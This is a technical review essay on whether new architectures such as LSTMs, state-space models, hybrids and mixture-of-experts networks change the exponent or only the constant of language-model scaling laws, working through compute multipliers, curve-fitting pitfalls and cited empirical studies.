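# Do new architectures change the exponent of AI scaling laws, or only the constant?

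## What scaling exponents and constants are, and what theory says sets them

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. Developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often billions of them) to improve its predictions. They measure its error by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over text it has not seen. A lower loss means better predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training.

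Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall. The usual one is a power law with a floor:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−γ)

Here C is the training compute and L is the loss of the best model that can be trained with it. Most large language models today use some version of the transformer, an architecture (network design) introduced in 2017. Researchers keep proposing changes to it and replacements for it, and each one that works lowers the curve of loss against compute. It may lower the curve by the same factor at every scale, or it may make the curve steeper, so that its advantage grows with compute. The two cases look much alike in a small experiment.

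The floor E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute can remove because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A·C^(−γ), is the reducible loss, and it plots against compute as a straight line on logarithmic axes. The constant A sets the line's height, and the scaling exponent γ sets its steepness. With γ = 0.10, ten times the compute removes 21% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes about 1,000 times the compute. With γ = 0.08, halving it takes about 5,800 times the compute.

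### The compute multiplier

Researchers convert gaps in loss into gaps in compute, because a loss gap of 0.05, for example, is harder to interpret. The compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, is how many times as much compute the old method needs to reach the same loss as the new one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function of compute rather than as a single number.

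Let the old method follow L = E + A1·C1^(−a) and the new one L = E + A2·C2^(−b), with the same floor because both predict the same text. At equal loss E drops out:

A1·C1^(−a) = A2·C2^(−b)

Solving for the new method's compute gives C2 = (A2/A1)^(1/b)·C1^(a/b). The multiplier is then

M = C1/C2 = (A1/A2)^(1/b)·C1^(1−a/b)

If a = b, the power of C1 is zero and M is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, M grows without limit.

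If a = 0.08, b = 0.10, and the two curves cross at 10^18 FLOP, then 1 − a/b = 0.2, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies M by 10^0.2, or about 1.58. After five tenfold increases, M is 10, so the new method needs only 10^22 FLOP to match the old method at 10^23. Someone who compared them at 10^19 FLOP would have seen a gain of only 1.58 and might have considered the improvement small. Comparing only the constants would also have been misleading. A2 is about 2.3 times A1, which makes the new method look worse, but A is the reducible loss at a single FLOP, and nobody trains models at that scale.

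The figure also depends on which method's compute is used. In terms of the new method's compute, the multiplier is (A1/A2)^(1/a)·C2^(b/a−1). The power of C2 is now 0.25, so M grows 1.78 times per tenfold increase in compute and 17.8 times over five orders of magnitude. Both figures are correct because they compare the methods at different points on the curves. To match the loss the new method reaches with 10^23 FLOP, the old method would need about 10^24.25 FLOP, which is further along the curves than the point where the old method spends 10^23.

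### How a constant can pass for an exponent

An exponent gap of 0.02 is small compared with the errors that fitting can introduce. One source of error is the floor, which nobody can observe directly. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) refitted the losses of six models from Pythia, an openly released family of language models, with and without a floor. Leaving the floor out nearly halved the exponent.

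A wrong estimate of the floor can also make two architectures with the same exponent appear to have different ones. Suppose both have γ = 0.10, and at some level of compute the old one's loss is 1.0 above the true floor and the new one's is 0.8 above it. If an analyst sets E too high by 0.2, the remainders become 0.8 and 0.6, and the local slopes become 0.125 and 0.133. The new architecture's curve then looks steeper, although only the constant differs. If E is too low, the new curve looks flatter instead. These errors are larger when the models are nearer the floor. Gundlach and colleagues tried floors from 1.6 to 2.2 and their exponents changed relatively little, probably because the losses of their small models were still roughly two units or more above any of those floors.

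The range of compute is a harder limit. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling and found that most trained only models under a billion parameters, and that there was no consensus on how far one may extrapolate. Extrapolated estimates can depend heavily on the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues extended small-scale curves for recurrent networks and transformers to 2023 compute budgets and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. When they changed the exponent gap by 25% either way, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 if they held the curve in place at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17 to 2.16 million if they held the constant A in place instead.

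Different fits to the same set of runs can give different exponents. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling law in 2022, and their original fit implies a compute exponent of 0.154. Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.178 when they fitted the same formula to data that others had reconstructed from the paper, and 0.16 when they replaced the formula with a small neural network. If 0.154 and 0.178 came from two architectures with the same floor, the multiplier would appear to grow by a factor of 1.36 with each tenfold increase in compute.

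Uneven tuning can also distort the comparison. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment step) changes with the size of the network. If a team retunes its new design at every size but keeps the old one on settings found at the smallest, the old design's curve becomes flatter for reasons unrelated to architecture. Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes for every family they compared, and still warn that better settings could change the scaling relationship. Results from Barkeshli and colleagues hint at how large the effect might be. In their two-layer transformers, the exponent for parameters was about 0.35 under the standard setup and about 0.5 under maximal update parameterization, a rule for rescaling initial weights and learning rates as a network widens. The two sets of runs also differed in batch size and in the length of text the model saw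 at once, so the rule may not explain the whole difference.

Then there is the axis. Many studies plot loss against parameters N or training tokens D, using the form that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted:

L(N, D) = E + P·N^(−α) + Q·D^(−β)

Training takes about 6ND FLOP. A run is compute-optimal if it splits its compute between N and D to reach the lowest loss, and across such runs γ = αβ/(α+β). Raising α or β alone therefore raises γ by a smaller percentage. With β = 0.28, for example, raising α by 18%, from 0.34 to 0.40, raises γ by only 7%.

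### A gain that grows with scale and no new architecture

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised growing parameters as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27, where C is training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. Part of the disagreement came from how parameters were counted. Barkeshli and colleagues could nearly reproduce either allocation of parameters by including or excluding the embedding parameters, the table that turns tokens into numbers.

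Gundlach and colleagues assumed the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculated the compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute Kaplan's older recipe uses than Chinchilla's to reach the same loss. Putting Kaplan's N and D into the formula gives one term that falls as C^(−0.248) and a second, due to limited data, that falls only as C^(−0.076). The multiplier is about 1 near 10^19 FLOP and 3.7 at 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023. The same formula gives about 18 at 10^24 FLOP. At very large compute only the data term matters, and the multiplier grows as C^0.508, more than tripling with each tenfold increase in compute.

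They call this scale-dependent gain "not an exponent shift", which is correct in their sense because the law relating loss to N and D did not change. It would still look like an exponent shift on a plot of loss against compute. The power 0.508 equals, within rounding, 1 − 0.076/0.154, which is the multiplier formula with those two exponents put in. Comparing an old network trained on the old recipe with a new network trained on the new one risks crediting the architecture with a gain that came from the allocation.

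### Theories that place the exponent in the data

Why loss follows a power law remains an open question. The older family of explanations attributes it to the structure of the data. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) models a trained network as mapping its inputs onto a surface of d dimensions, far fewer than the raw data has, and dividing that surface into cells. A network with N parameters can form about N cells, each of width s = N^(−1/d). If it fits a linear function in each cell, its error is about s². Common losses grow as the square of the error, so loss falls as s^4 = N^(−4/d), which gives α ≈ 4/d.

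Sharma and Kaplan's prediction held closely for synthetic data whose dimension they could set, but less well for language. The measured exponent of GPT-type models, about 0.076, implies a d of about 53, while the measured dimension was at least 90. This result is consistent with the theory, which strictly gives only a lower bound, α ≥ 4/d. But the bound is loose, since a d of 90 or more puts it at 0.044 or less. Sharma and Kaplan say that architecture affects the exponent only through d, and that the best architectures should tend to have the smallest d. They expected this effect to be small because different networks seemed to scale alike on the same data.

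In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues distinguish two scaling regimes. In the first, the model has far more data than its size calls for, or the network is very wide for its data. The remaining error then comes from random variation and shrinks as 1/D or 1/width, respectively. They found this exponent of 1 across a variety of architectures and datasets. Practical models are closer to the second regime, where error is limited by how finely the model resolves the data. There the exponent depends on the data's intrinsic dimension d or, in linear models, on the spectrum of the kernel, a function that measures how similarly the model treats any two inputs. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls with exponent α.

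Image experiments by Bahri and colleagues suggest that the exponent depends mostly on the inputs. Merging 100 categories into fewer left the exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it strongly. But a kernel depends on the network as much as on the data, and they saw signs of the network's influence too. The exponent rose with width up to a critical width, and networks with trained features scaled noticeably better than ones with random features. They suggest using the exponent as a target for automated architecture search. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) proposes testing this dependence by pairing each of two learning systems with each of two tasks and checking whether the system that scales faster changes with the task.

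*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the geometry with a list of discrete skills. The k-th most useful skill matters for a share of the text proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and networks learn skills from most to least useful. Once a network has learned n skills, the reducible loss is the total frequency of the skills it still lacks, which falls as n^(−α). If each skill occupies c parameters, a network with N parameters learns n = N/c skills, and loss falls as (N/c)^(−α). Learning a skill also requires some minimum number of examples, which gives an exponent of α/(α+1) for data.

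An architecture could most obviously improve the number of parameters each skill needs, but that number affects only the constant. If a design halves it for every skill, the model needs half as many parameters to reach any given loss. The exponent would change only if the reduction were larger for rare skills than for common ones. That case is excluded by the assumption that all skills need the same number of parameters.

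The evidence for this model is mixed. On an artificial task with 500 subtasks of power-law frequency, networks behaved as it predicts. For Pythia, Michaud and colleagues measured α at 0.083, which implies that skill frequencies fall with a slope of −1.08. Their clustering of one small model's behaviour gave a slope of −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The 0.083 comes from the fit without a floor that Barkeshli and colleagues later criticised, and doubling it would bring the predicted slope nearer the measured one. The data exponent is a bigger problem, because the model requires it to be smaller than the parameter exponent. It is smaller in the original Chinchilla fit (0.28 against 0.34) but larger in the refit (0.37 against 0.35). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also reports that the model usually predicts too low an exponent for training steps.

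### Power laws without power laws in the data

Random-graph experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues challenge an assumption these theories often share, that a power law in the loss comes from a power law in the data. They built a graph of about 8,000 nodes joined at random by about 50,000 edges, and trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on it. Neither the graph nor the walks contain any power law. The loss still followed a power law, with an exponent averaging 1.03 in parameters and 0.75 in data, and power-law curves fitted far better than exponential ones.

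They then made the data more language-like in stages. The parameter exponent was 0.98 for text generated from word-pair frequencies alone, 0.55 for text from a one-layer transformer, and about 0.5 for both text from a two-layer transformer and real text. The data exponent stayed near 0.5 throughout. So the power law need not come from the data, but the data's complexity still affects at least one exponent.

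Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that generic mechanisms fix the exponents of current language models, whatever the details of data or design. They offer this as a hypothesis that still needs verification. Their formula is

L = E + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where τ is training time (the learning rate summed over all steps), m the network's width and ℓ its depth in layers.

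The one-third exponent comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. In text, one continuation is often nearly certain, and softmax approaches certainty only as one score pulls far ahead of the rest. As that happens, the corrections from training shrink and the loss falls more and more slowly. *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* (2026) limits this result to an intermediate stage of training. The width term arises because networks store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) attributes the 1/ℓ depth term to layers that do much the same job and average out one another's errors.

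The parameter count N is roughly 12m²ℓ, where m is width and ℓ is depth. At the best shape, width and depth each grow as N^(1/3). In a single pass through the data, dataset size D grows roughly in proportion to training time τ. The exponents are therefore α = β = 1/3 and γ = 1/6.

That value, 0.167, falls within the range of the three Chinchilla figures, 0.154, 0.16 and 0.178. When Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary, four Pythia models gave values between 0.31 and 0.37. Most of their fits, however, fix the exponents and adjust only the constants, which shows that the data are consistent with one-third but does not rule out nearby values. For small transformers, Gundlach and colleagues measured a compute exponent of 0.093, well below 0.167. Liu and Gore allow for an earlier stage of training in which predictions are still vague and exponents depend on the data. If they are right, small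 experiments that find different exponents for two architectures may be measuring a stage that large models move past.

Their firmest prediction is about changes of architecture. If the mechanisms stay the same, mixture-of-experts networks, which run only a few of their many sub-networks on each piece of text, and looped transformers, which reuse the same layers several times, should keep the same exponents and differ only in their constants. Removing attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another, would not obviously improve the exponents either. According to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), the one-third exponent persists as long as any softmax in the network is learning a sharply peaked distribution, and language models of other designs usually end in a softmax too.

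A better exponent would need a different mechanism. Liu and Gore mention one in which successive layers act as small steps of a single smooth process, which would make the depth term fall as 1/ℓ^3. If the other two terms stayed the same and the network's shape were re-optimized, γ would rise from 1/6 to 3/16. The multiplier would then grow by a factor of about 1.3 for each tenfold increase in compute.

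## Replacing the network family: recurrent, convolutional and attention models

Replacing attention with recurrence or convolution is about the largest architectural change researchers have tested. If Liu and Gore are right that removing attention doesn't change the exponent, the scaling curves of these families should be parallel.

A recurrent network processes text one token at a time and summarises the earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design for language models before 2017, works this way. A convolutional network combines each token, or each patch of an image, with its near neighbours. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones in the context, which is the text the model processes at once. It does not have to compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory, but the computation it requires grows with the square of the context's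 length.

### Early evidence for a fixed exponent

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues compared networks on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They split each dataset into subsets whose sizes spanned two to three orders of magnitude, searched for the best model size for each subset, and fitted a power law relating error to the amount of data.

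For word-level language modelling, Hestness and colleagues used LSTMs of two and four layers and recurrent highway networks, whose internal structure is quite different. The data exponents were all within 1% of 0.0656. The four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5% worse than the two-layer ones but improved at the same relative rate. In speech recognition, a network of convolutional and recurrent layers and one that added attention to recurrent layers both had an exponent of 0.299. Exponents differed between tasks, from about 0.07 for word-level language modelling to about 0.3 for speech and images. Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures shift the curve down without making it steeper, and wrote that they had yet to find anything that changed the exponent.

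Their language models were all recurrent, so the study could not have detected a difference between recurrence and attention in that task. The exponents also apply to the amount of data rather than compute, and two architectures with equal data exponents can have different compute exponents. The parameter count of the best two-layer LSTM grew as D^0.69, where D is the size of the dataset, and that of the best four-layer LSTM grew as D^0.78. If compute is proportional to parameters times data, loss falls as C^(−0.0388) for the two-layer network and C^(−0.0369) for the four-layer one. The compute multiplier between them would then grow slightly, by about 12% with each tenfold increase in compute.

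Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues found a similar result for translation in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022). They trained two kinds of transformer and a hybrid with a transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, each with about 300 million parameters, on up to 512 million sentence pairs. A single data exponent of 0.285 fitted all three closely. With that exponent, the hybrid needs about 8% more data than the standard encoder-decoder transformer to reach the same loss when data is the bottleneck. However, they imposed the common exponent on the fit, which is a weaker test than fitting each curve freely and finding that the exponents agree. They also left open whether the result would hold for very different architectures. By contrast, training on machine-translated source sentences lowered the exponent from about 0.28 to about 0.2.

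### Rankings that change with scale

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with transformers, using the same text and the same 1,024-token context. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. The LSTM's fixed-size memory would explain this, since it has to hold more as the text goes on. The size of the gap therefore depends on the length of context over which the loss is averaged. The comparison plots loss against parameters, so it does not give the compute multiplier.

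Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google (2023) made a much broader comparison in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, training more than 100 models of ten architectures, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each architecture's results and reported its slope. In the selected results below, the large models use roughly 9 to 12 times as much compute per pass as the small ones.

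| Architecture | Loss, small model | Loss, large model | Published slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 2.02 | 1.61 | 0.54 |
| Transformer with gated linear units | 1.97 | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| Evolved Transformer (attention and convolution, found by automated search) | 2.04 | 1.62 | 0.44 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 2.10 | 1.76 | 0.32 |
| Performer (cheaper approximation of attention) | 2.44 | 2.16 | 0.25 |
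| ALBERT (all layers share one set of parameters) | 2.36 | 2.20 | 0.08 |

The standard transformer had the steepest slope but not the lowest loss at every size. At the smallest size, the Evolved Transformer had a slightly lower loss (2.45 against 2.47). At the largest, it had a higher loss (1.55 against 1.49) despite using more compute, so a team that tested only small models would have chosen the architecture that did worse at the largest size.

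These slopes differ from scaling exponents because they measure the fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute (0.54 for the standard transformer), with no floor subtracted. They also reflect growth in model size alone, because Tay and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps and counted the compute of a single pass. A new design that removed 10% of the reducible loss at every scale would have the same exponent, but its slope on this measure would be 10% smaller. The transformer with gated linear units looks like such a case. Its slope was 9% smaller than the standard transformer's, and its loss was equal or lower at every size.

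That argument cannot explain the Performer's shallow slope. Its loss was higher throughout, which at an equal exponent would have made its slope steeper. But the published slope of 0.25 may be too shallow. A line through the losses of the Performer's four main sizes falls by about 0.49 per tenfold increase in compute, perhaps because the published fit included other variants. The standard transformer's line over the same four sizes falls by 0.59. ALBERT's curve is flat because its layers share parameters, so it grew only from 15 to 34 million parameters while the standard transformer grew from 60 to 738 million.

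Tay and colleagues acknowledge that some of the designs might have worked at larger sizes with better settings. Their results are good evidence that rankings can change with scale, but rather weak evidence about how much the exponents differ.

### LSTMs against transformers, with compute on the axis

Gundlach and colleagues measured compute exponents for both families by training a modern transformer, a transformer with 2017-style components and a one-layer LSTM on C4, a collection of web text. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. After subtracting an assumed loss floor of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best loss at each level of compute from 10^16 FLOP up. The exponent was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the 2017-style one and 0.067 for the LSTM.

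The LSTM needed 7.9 times the modern transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5. The LSTM's compute rose about a hundredfold between those two points, so the ratio nearly doubled with each tenfold increase. A difference in exponents should produce this pattern.

The gain from the older transformer to the newer one, by contrast, is nearly independent of scale, and Gundlach and colleagues treat it as fully so. With exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, the multiplier grows by about 10% with each tenfold increase in compute.

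They also ran ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Most gains were below a factor of two:

| Change | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalizing activations before each sublayer rather than after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
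| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Choice of learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The gains from separate components did not multiply when Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of them together. The results for each component alone predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency, but the fitted curves showed only a 1.33-fold loss. Individual training curves gave 2.7-fold, so the size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an old part does more damage in a modern design than it did in its original one.

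### How far to trust the LSTM result

The models were tiny, and the LSTMs were effectively even smaller than their parameter counts suggest, because most of their parameters were in the embedding table. The vocabulary had 50,257 entries, so at the largest LSTM's width of 384, the table held 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters. The recurrent part, which carries information from one token to the next, had only about 1.2 million. In the largest transformer, the table held less than half of the parameters. As the LSTMs grew, most of the added compute therefore went into converting between vocabulary entries and vectors. An LSTM with a large recurrent part might follow a different slope, but it is hard to say whether it would be steeper or shallower.

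Depth also complicates the comparison, because the transformers became deeper as they became wider, while the LSTM stayed at one layer. This was because two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size tested and had a lower exponent. But the best depth might be different at a thousand times the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues used sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably helped the LSTM, since Kaplan and colleagues had found that LSTMs come closest to matching transformers early in the context. But Gundlach and colleagues also backpropagated gradients through only 32 tokens at a time, which makes longer dependencies harder for an LSTM to learn.

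Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates for every family but found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and took most other settings from a 2017 recipe. Departing from that recipe by removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. If other settings are wrong by an amount that grows with size, the LSTM's curve will look too flat.

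The assumed floor matters less than the exponent gap. When Gundlach and colleagues fitted the floor, allowing values between 1.3 and 2.2, it came out close to 1.9 for all three families. If the LSTM's exponent were a quarter of the gap closer to the transformer's, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 1.6 per tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, instead of 1.9. If it were a quarter of the gap further away, the multiplier would grow by a factor of 2.2. These differences are modest over the measured range, but they compound, which is why the extrapolated total for 2023 was so sensitive to the gap.

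Separate work by Droppo and Elibol (2021), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, also found steeper scaling for transformers than for LSTMs, in this case in speech models. The classic LSTM probably does scale worse than the transformer, but the size of the exponent gap is much less certain, and so is whether the gap persists at large scale.

### Newer recurrent networks and hybrids

The LSTM's flat curve need not apply to all recurrent networks. Classic LSTMs are slow to train because each step has to wait for the previous one. Newer recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, simplify the memory update so that hardware can process a whole passage in parallel. When Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba in 2023, they found that it matched a strong transformer recipe in models of up to about 1.3 billion parameters.

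The largest comparison of this kind is *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 672 training runs with 80 million to 7 billion parameters and up to 2 trillion tokens. It compared xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM, with a transformer modelled on Llama 2. xLSTM reached a lower loss at every level of compute, over almost five orders of magnitude. However, the same group developed xLSTM and trained both families with a recipe derived from xLSTM's, so the transformers may not have performed as well as they could have.

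Beck and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each ratio of tokens to parameters, from 22 to 2,200, and report "consistent power-law exponents", meaning that xLSTM's exponent stayed the same across those ratios, as the transformer's does. This shows that small xLSTM models keep improving when trained on very large amounts of data. The phrase does not mean that the two architectures have the same exponent, or that xLSTM's is better.

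Their explanation for the advantage suggests a gain in the constant. The best models of both families fell close to a single line when loss was plotted against parameters. At a given level of compute, xLSTM could have more parameters because its memory update takes less compute than attention. That saving should shrink as models grow at a fixed context length. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, attention over 8,192 tokens adds about 89% to the rest of the compute in a network of width 768, but only 17% at width 4,096. An advantage that came only from this saving would therefore shrink with scale, whereas one from a better exponent would grow.

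Hybrids keep some attention layers and replace the rest with recurrent ones. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, Allen Institute for AI, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with three recurrent layers for every attention layer and compared it with Olmo 3, a closely matched transformer. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a compute multiplier of about 1.5. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it matched the transformer with 49% fewer tokens, a multiplier of about 2.

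Merrill and colleagues' fits show a gain in the constant, although they describe the hybrid as scaling better. In smaller controlled runs, the architectures' exponents were statistically indistinguishable, and the hybrid had a lower coefficient on the data term. They attribute the gain to the range of procedures a network can represent. A hybrid can in principle solve some problems related to executing code that neither attention nor this kind of recurrent layer can solve alone, and they argue that this ability also speeds up learning on unrelated tasks.

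Exponents that experiments cannot distinguish may still differ. With exponents of 0.15 and 0.16, for example, the multiplier would grow by only about 15% per tenfold increase in compute. That growth is hard to detect in small runs, but it would double the multiplier over five orders of magnitude of compute.

*Complex KDA* (2026) tests recurrent and hybrid models built on Kimi Delta Attention, which is a recurrent layer despite its name. These models' lead over the transformer shrank when small versions were trained on far more data than is compute-optimal. The fitted exponents differ somewhat between architectures but do not clearly show this decline. They also depend on the floor, since fixing it at a lower value from another study reduced the data exponent. An architecture's lead can therefore change with the amount of training data without the fitted exponents capturing the change.

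The clearest advantage of the newer designs is on long contexts. When Beck and colleagues lengthened the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the compute-optimal transformer became markedly smaller because attention used more of the available compute, while the compute-optimal xLSTM hardly changed in size. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a standard attention layer must store 512 mebibytes in memory, compared with about 1 mebibyte for their recurrent layer. Their hybrid model also scored 76.9 on a 64,000-token version of RULER, a long-context test, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 using the same method of extending the context. These gains grow with the length of the text, which is separate from how steeply loss falls with training compute.

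### Convolutional networks on text and images

Convolution has done poorly as a replacement for attention in text. In experiments by Tay and colleagues, lightweight convolutions nearly matched the standard transformer at the smallest size, with a loss of 2.50 against 2.47, but fell behind at the largest size, with 1.75 against 1.49. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the largest convolutional model scored 64.1 and the largest standard transformer 81.5. Tay and colleagues point out that such tasks generally require relating separate parts of the input, which convolutions are not equipped to do.

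Images are a more favourable case for convolutional networks, since neighbouring patches carry much of the information. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), by Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, challenged many researchers' expectation that vision transformers, which apply attention to image patches, would outperform them once datasets became large enough. The team pretrained convolutional networks of increasing size on about 4 billion labelled images and found that loss followed a power law in compute. After further training on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, the networks matched the accuracy others had reported for vision transformers with similar compute budgets. The comparison used published accuracies rather than two loss curves fitted on the same data, so it is evidence against a large gap at those budgets but cannot show whether the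 exponents are equal.

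## Changing the transformer from within: shape, experts and growth during training

Changing parts of the transformer is less drastic than replacing the whole architecture. Each layer combines attention with a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Developers can change the number and width of the layers, replace the feed-forward networks with sets of experts, or add layers partway through training.

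### Width, depth and attention heads

Kaplan and colleagues varied one feature of a transformer's shape at a time while keeping the number of parameters fixed, not counting the embedding table. When they added layers, they made each one narrower to compensate. They also varied the width of the feed-forward networks and the number of attention heads, which are copies of attention that run side by side within a layer. Changing the ratio of width to depth 40-fold had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600. Only models with fewer than two layers or with extreme proportions departed clearly from the common trend.

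Lowering the loss by 3% takes about 1.8 times the compute under Kaplan and colleagues' compute law, which has an exponent of 0.050 and no irreducible loss term. That factor is close to the largest single gain in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations.

Shape affects only the constant if the best proportions are the same at every size. Fahim and Karim (2026) argue in *The Depth Delusion* that they are not. They estimate from 30 transformers, with 17 million to 7 billion parameters, that the best width grows as C^0.34 and the best depth only as C^0.12, where C is training compute. A 64-layer model with 6.38 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model with 6.86 billion. By the Chinchilla formula, the difference in parameters should account for only about 0.005 of that. If they are right, models with fixed proportions get further from the best shape as they grow, which makes their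 loss curve flatter than it would be with the best shape at each size. A design that merely works better at large depths could then appear to have a better exponent.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one feed-forward network with many, called experts, and leaves attention as it was. It handles each token in four steps:

1. A small router multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, which gives one score per expert.
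2. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
3. The layer runs only the few experts with the highest probabilities, sometimes just one.
4. It weights their outputs by the probabilities and adds them together.

Training adjusts the router and the experts together. Developers usually add a term to the training objective that spreads tokens evenly, since otherwise the router may send most of them to a few experts.

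Each token passes through only some of the experts, so training compute depends on the parameters active for each token, and the total can be far larger. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, Ant Group, 2025) describes Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion parameters but uses only 28.8 billion for each token. A dense model of the same total size would need about ten times the compute per token. The hardware must still store every expert, so there is no saving in memory.

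### Why two studies disagreed about large models

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models with up to 512 experts per layer and gave each one 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. They fitted

log L = a·log N + b·log X + c·log N·log X + d

where N is the number of active parameters and X the number of experts, adjusted at very small and very large counts. The product term allows the benefit of experts to depend on model size. For their best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. Loss then falls with the number of experts as X^(−0.036) when N is 10^8, but only as X^(−0.018) when N is 10^10. Doubling the experts lowers the loss by 2.5% in the smaller model and 1.2% in the larger one.

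The benefit reaches zero near N = 10^12. Clark and colleagues estimated this cut-off at 937 billion parameters. For two other routing methods, where c was 0.012, they estimated cut-offs of 85 billion and 83 billion. They warned that all three figures depended heavily on the number of training tokens and should rise with longer training.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the number of tokens from 16 billion to 130 billion across more than 100 runs. They also varied granularity, G, by splitting each expert into G smaller ones and sending each token to G times as many. This leaves the active parameters unchanged but gives the router more combinations to choose from. Their formula is

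L = E + (g/G^κ + P)/N^α + Q/D^β

This is the Chinchilla formula with an added term for granularity, and N is now the total number of parameters. The total size of the experts was fixed at 64 times that of an ordinary feed-forward network, so total and active parameters grew together. At a fixed granularity, α and β give the compute exponent γ in the same way as for Chinchilla:

| Model | α (parameters) | β (data) | γ (compute) |
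|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.0645 |
| Dense | 0.126 | 0.127 | 0.0633 |

With D fixed, only α affects the slope, and the dense model has the steeper curve. If tokens grow along with parameters, β matters too, and the mixture has the slightly steeper curve. Clark and colleagues measured only the case where D is fixed. They trained on 130 billion tokens, which is 130 per active parameter at N = 10^9 but would be only 0.13 at N = 10^12, and their formula has no data term to account for the shortage. A shortage should also hurt a mixture more than a dense model, because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. With 64 experts and one chosen per token, 130 billion tokens is about 2 billion per expert.

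Krajewski and colleagues conclude that undertraining explains why Clark and colleagues predicted dense models would overtake mixtures. Krajewski's fitted formula only partly supports this, because it predicts that the mixture's advantage narrows as N grows at a fixed token count but does not disappear. At 130 billion tokens, the formula's data term is 0.72 for the mixture and 1.04 for the dense model, so the mixture stays ahead however large N becomes.

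### How fast the advantage grows

Krajewski and colleagues calculate that a compute-optimal mixture trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this multiplier passes 40 beyond 10^25 FLOP. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had 3.7 billion parameters in total, which by their own formula means fewer than 100 million active ones. The two values of γ also differ by only 2%. At a fixed granularity, the rounded coefficients imply that the multiplier grows by about 5% with each tenfold increase in compute, but going from 20 to 40 over five such increases requires growth of about 15% each time.

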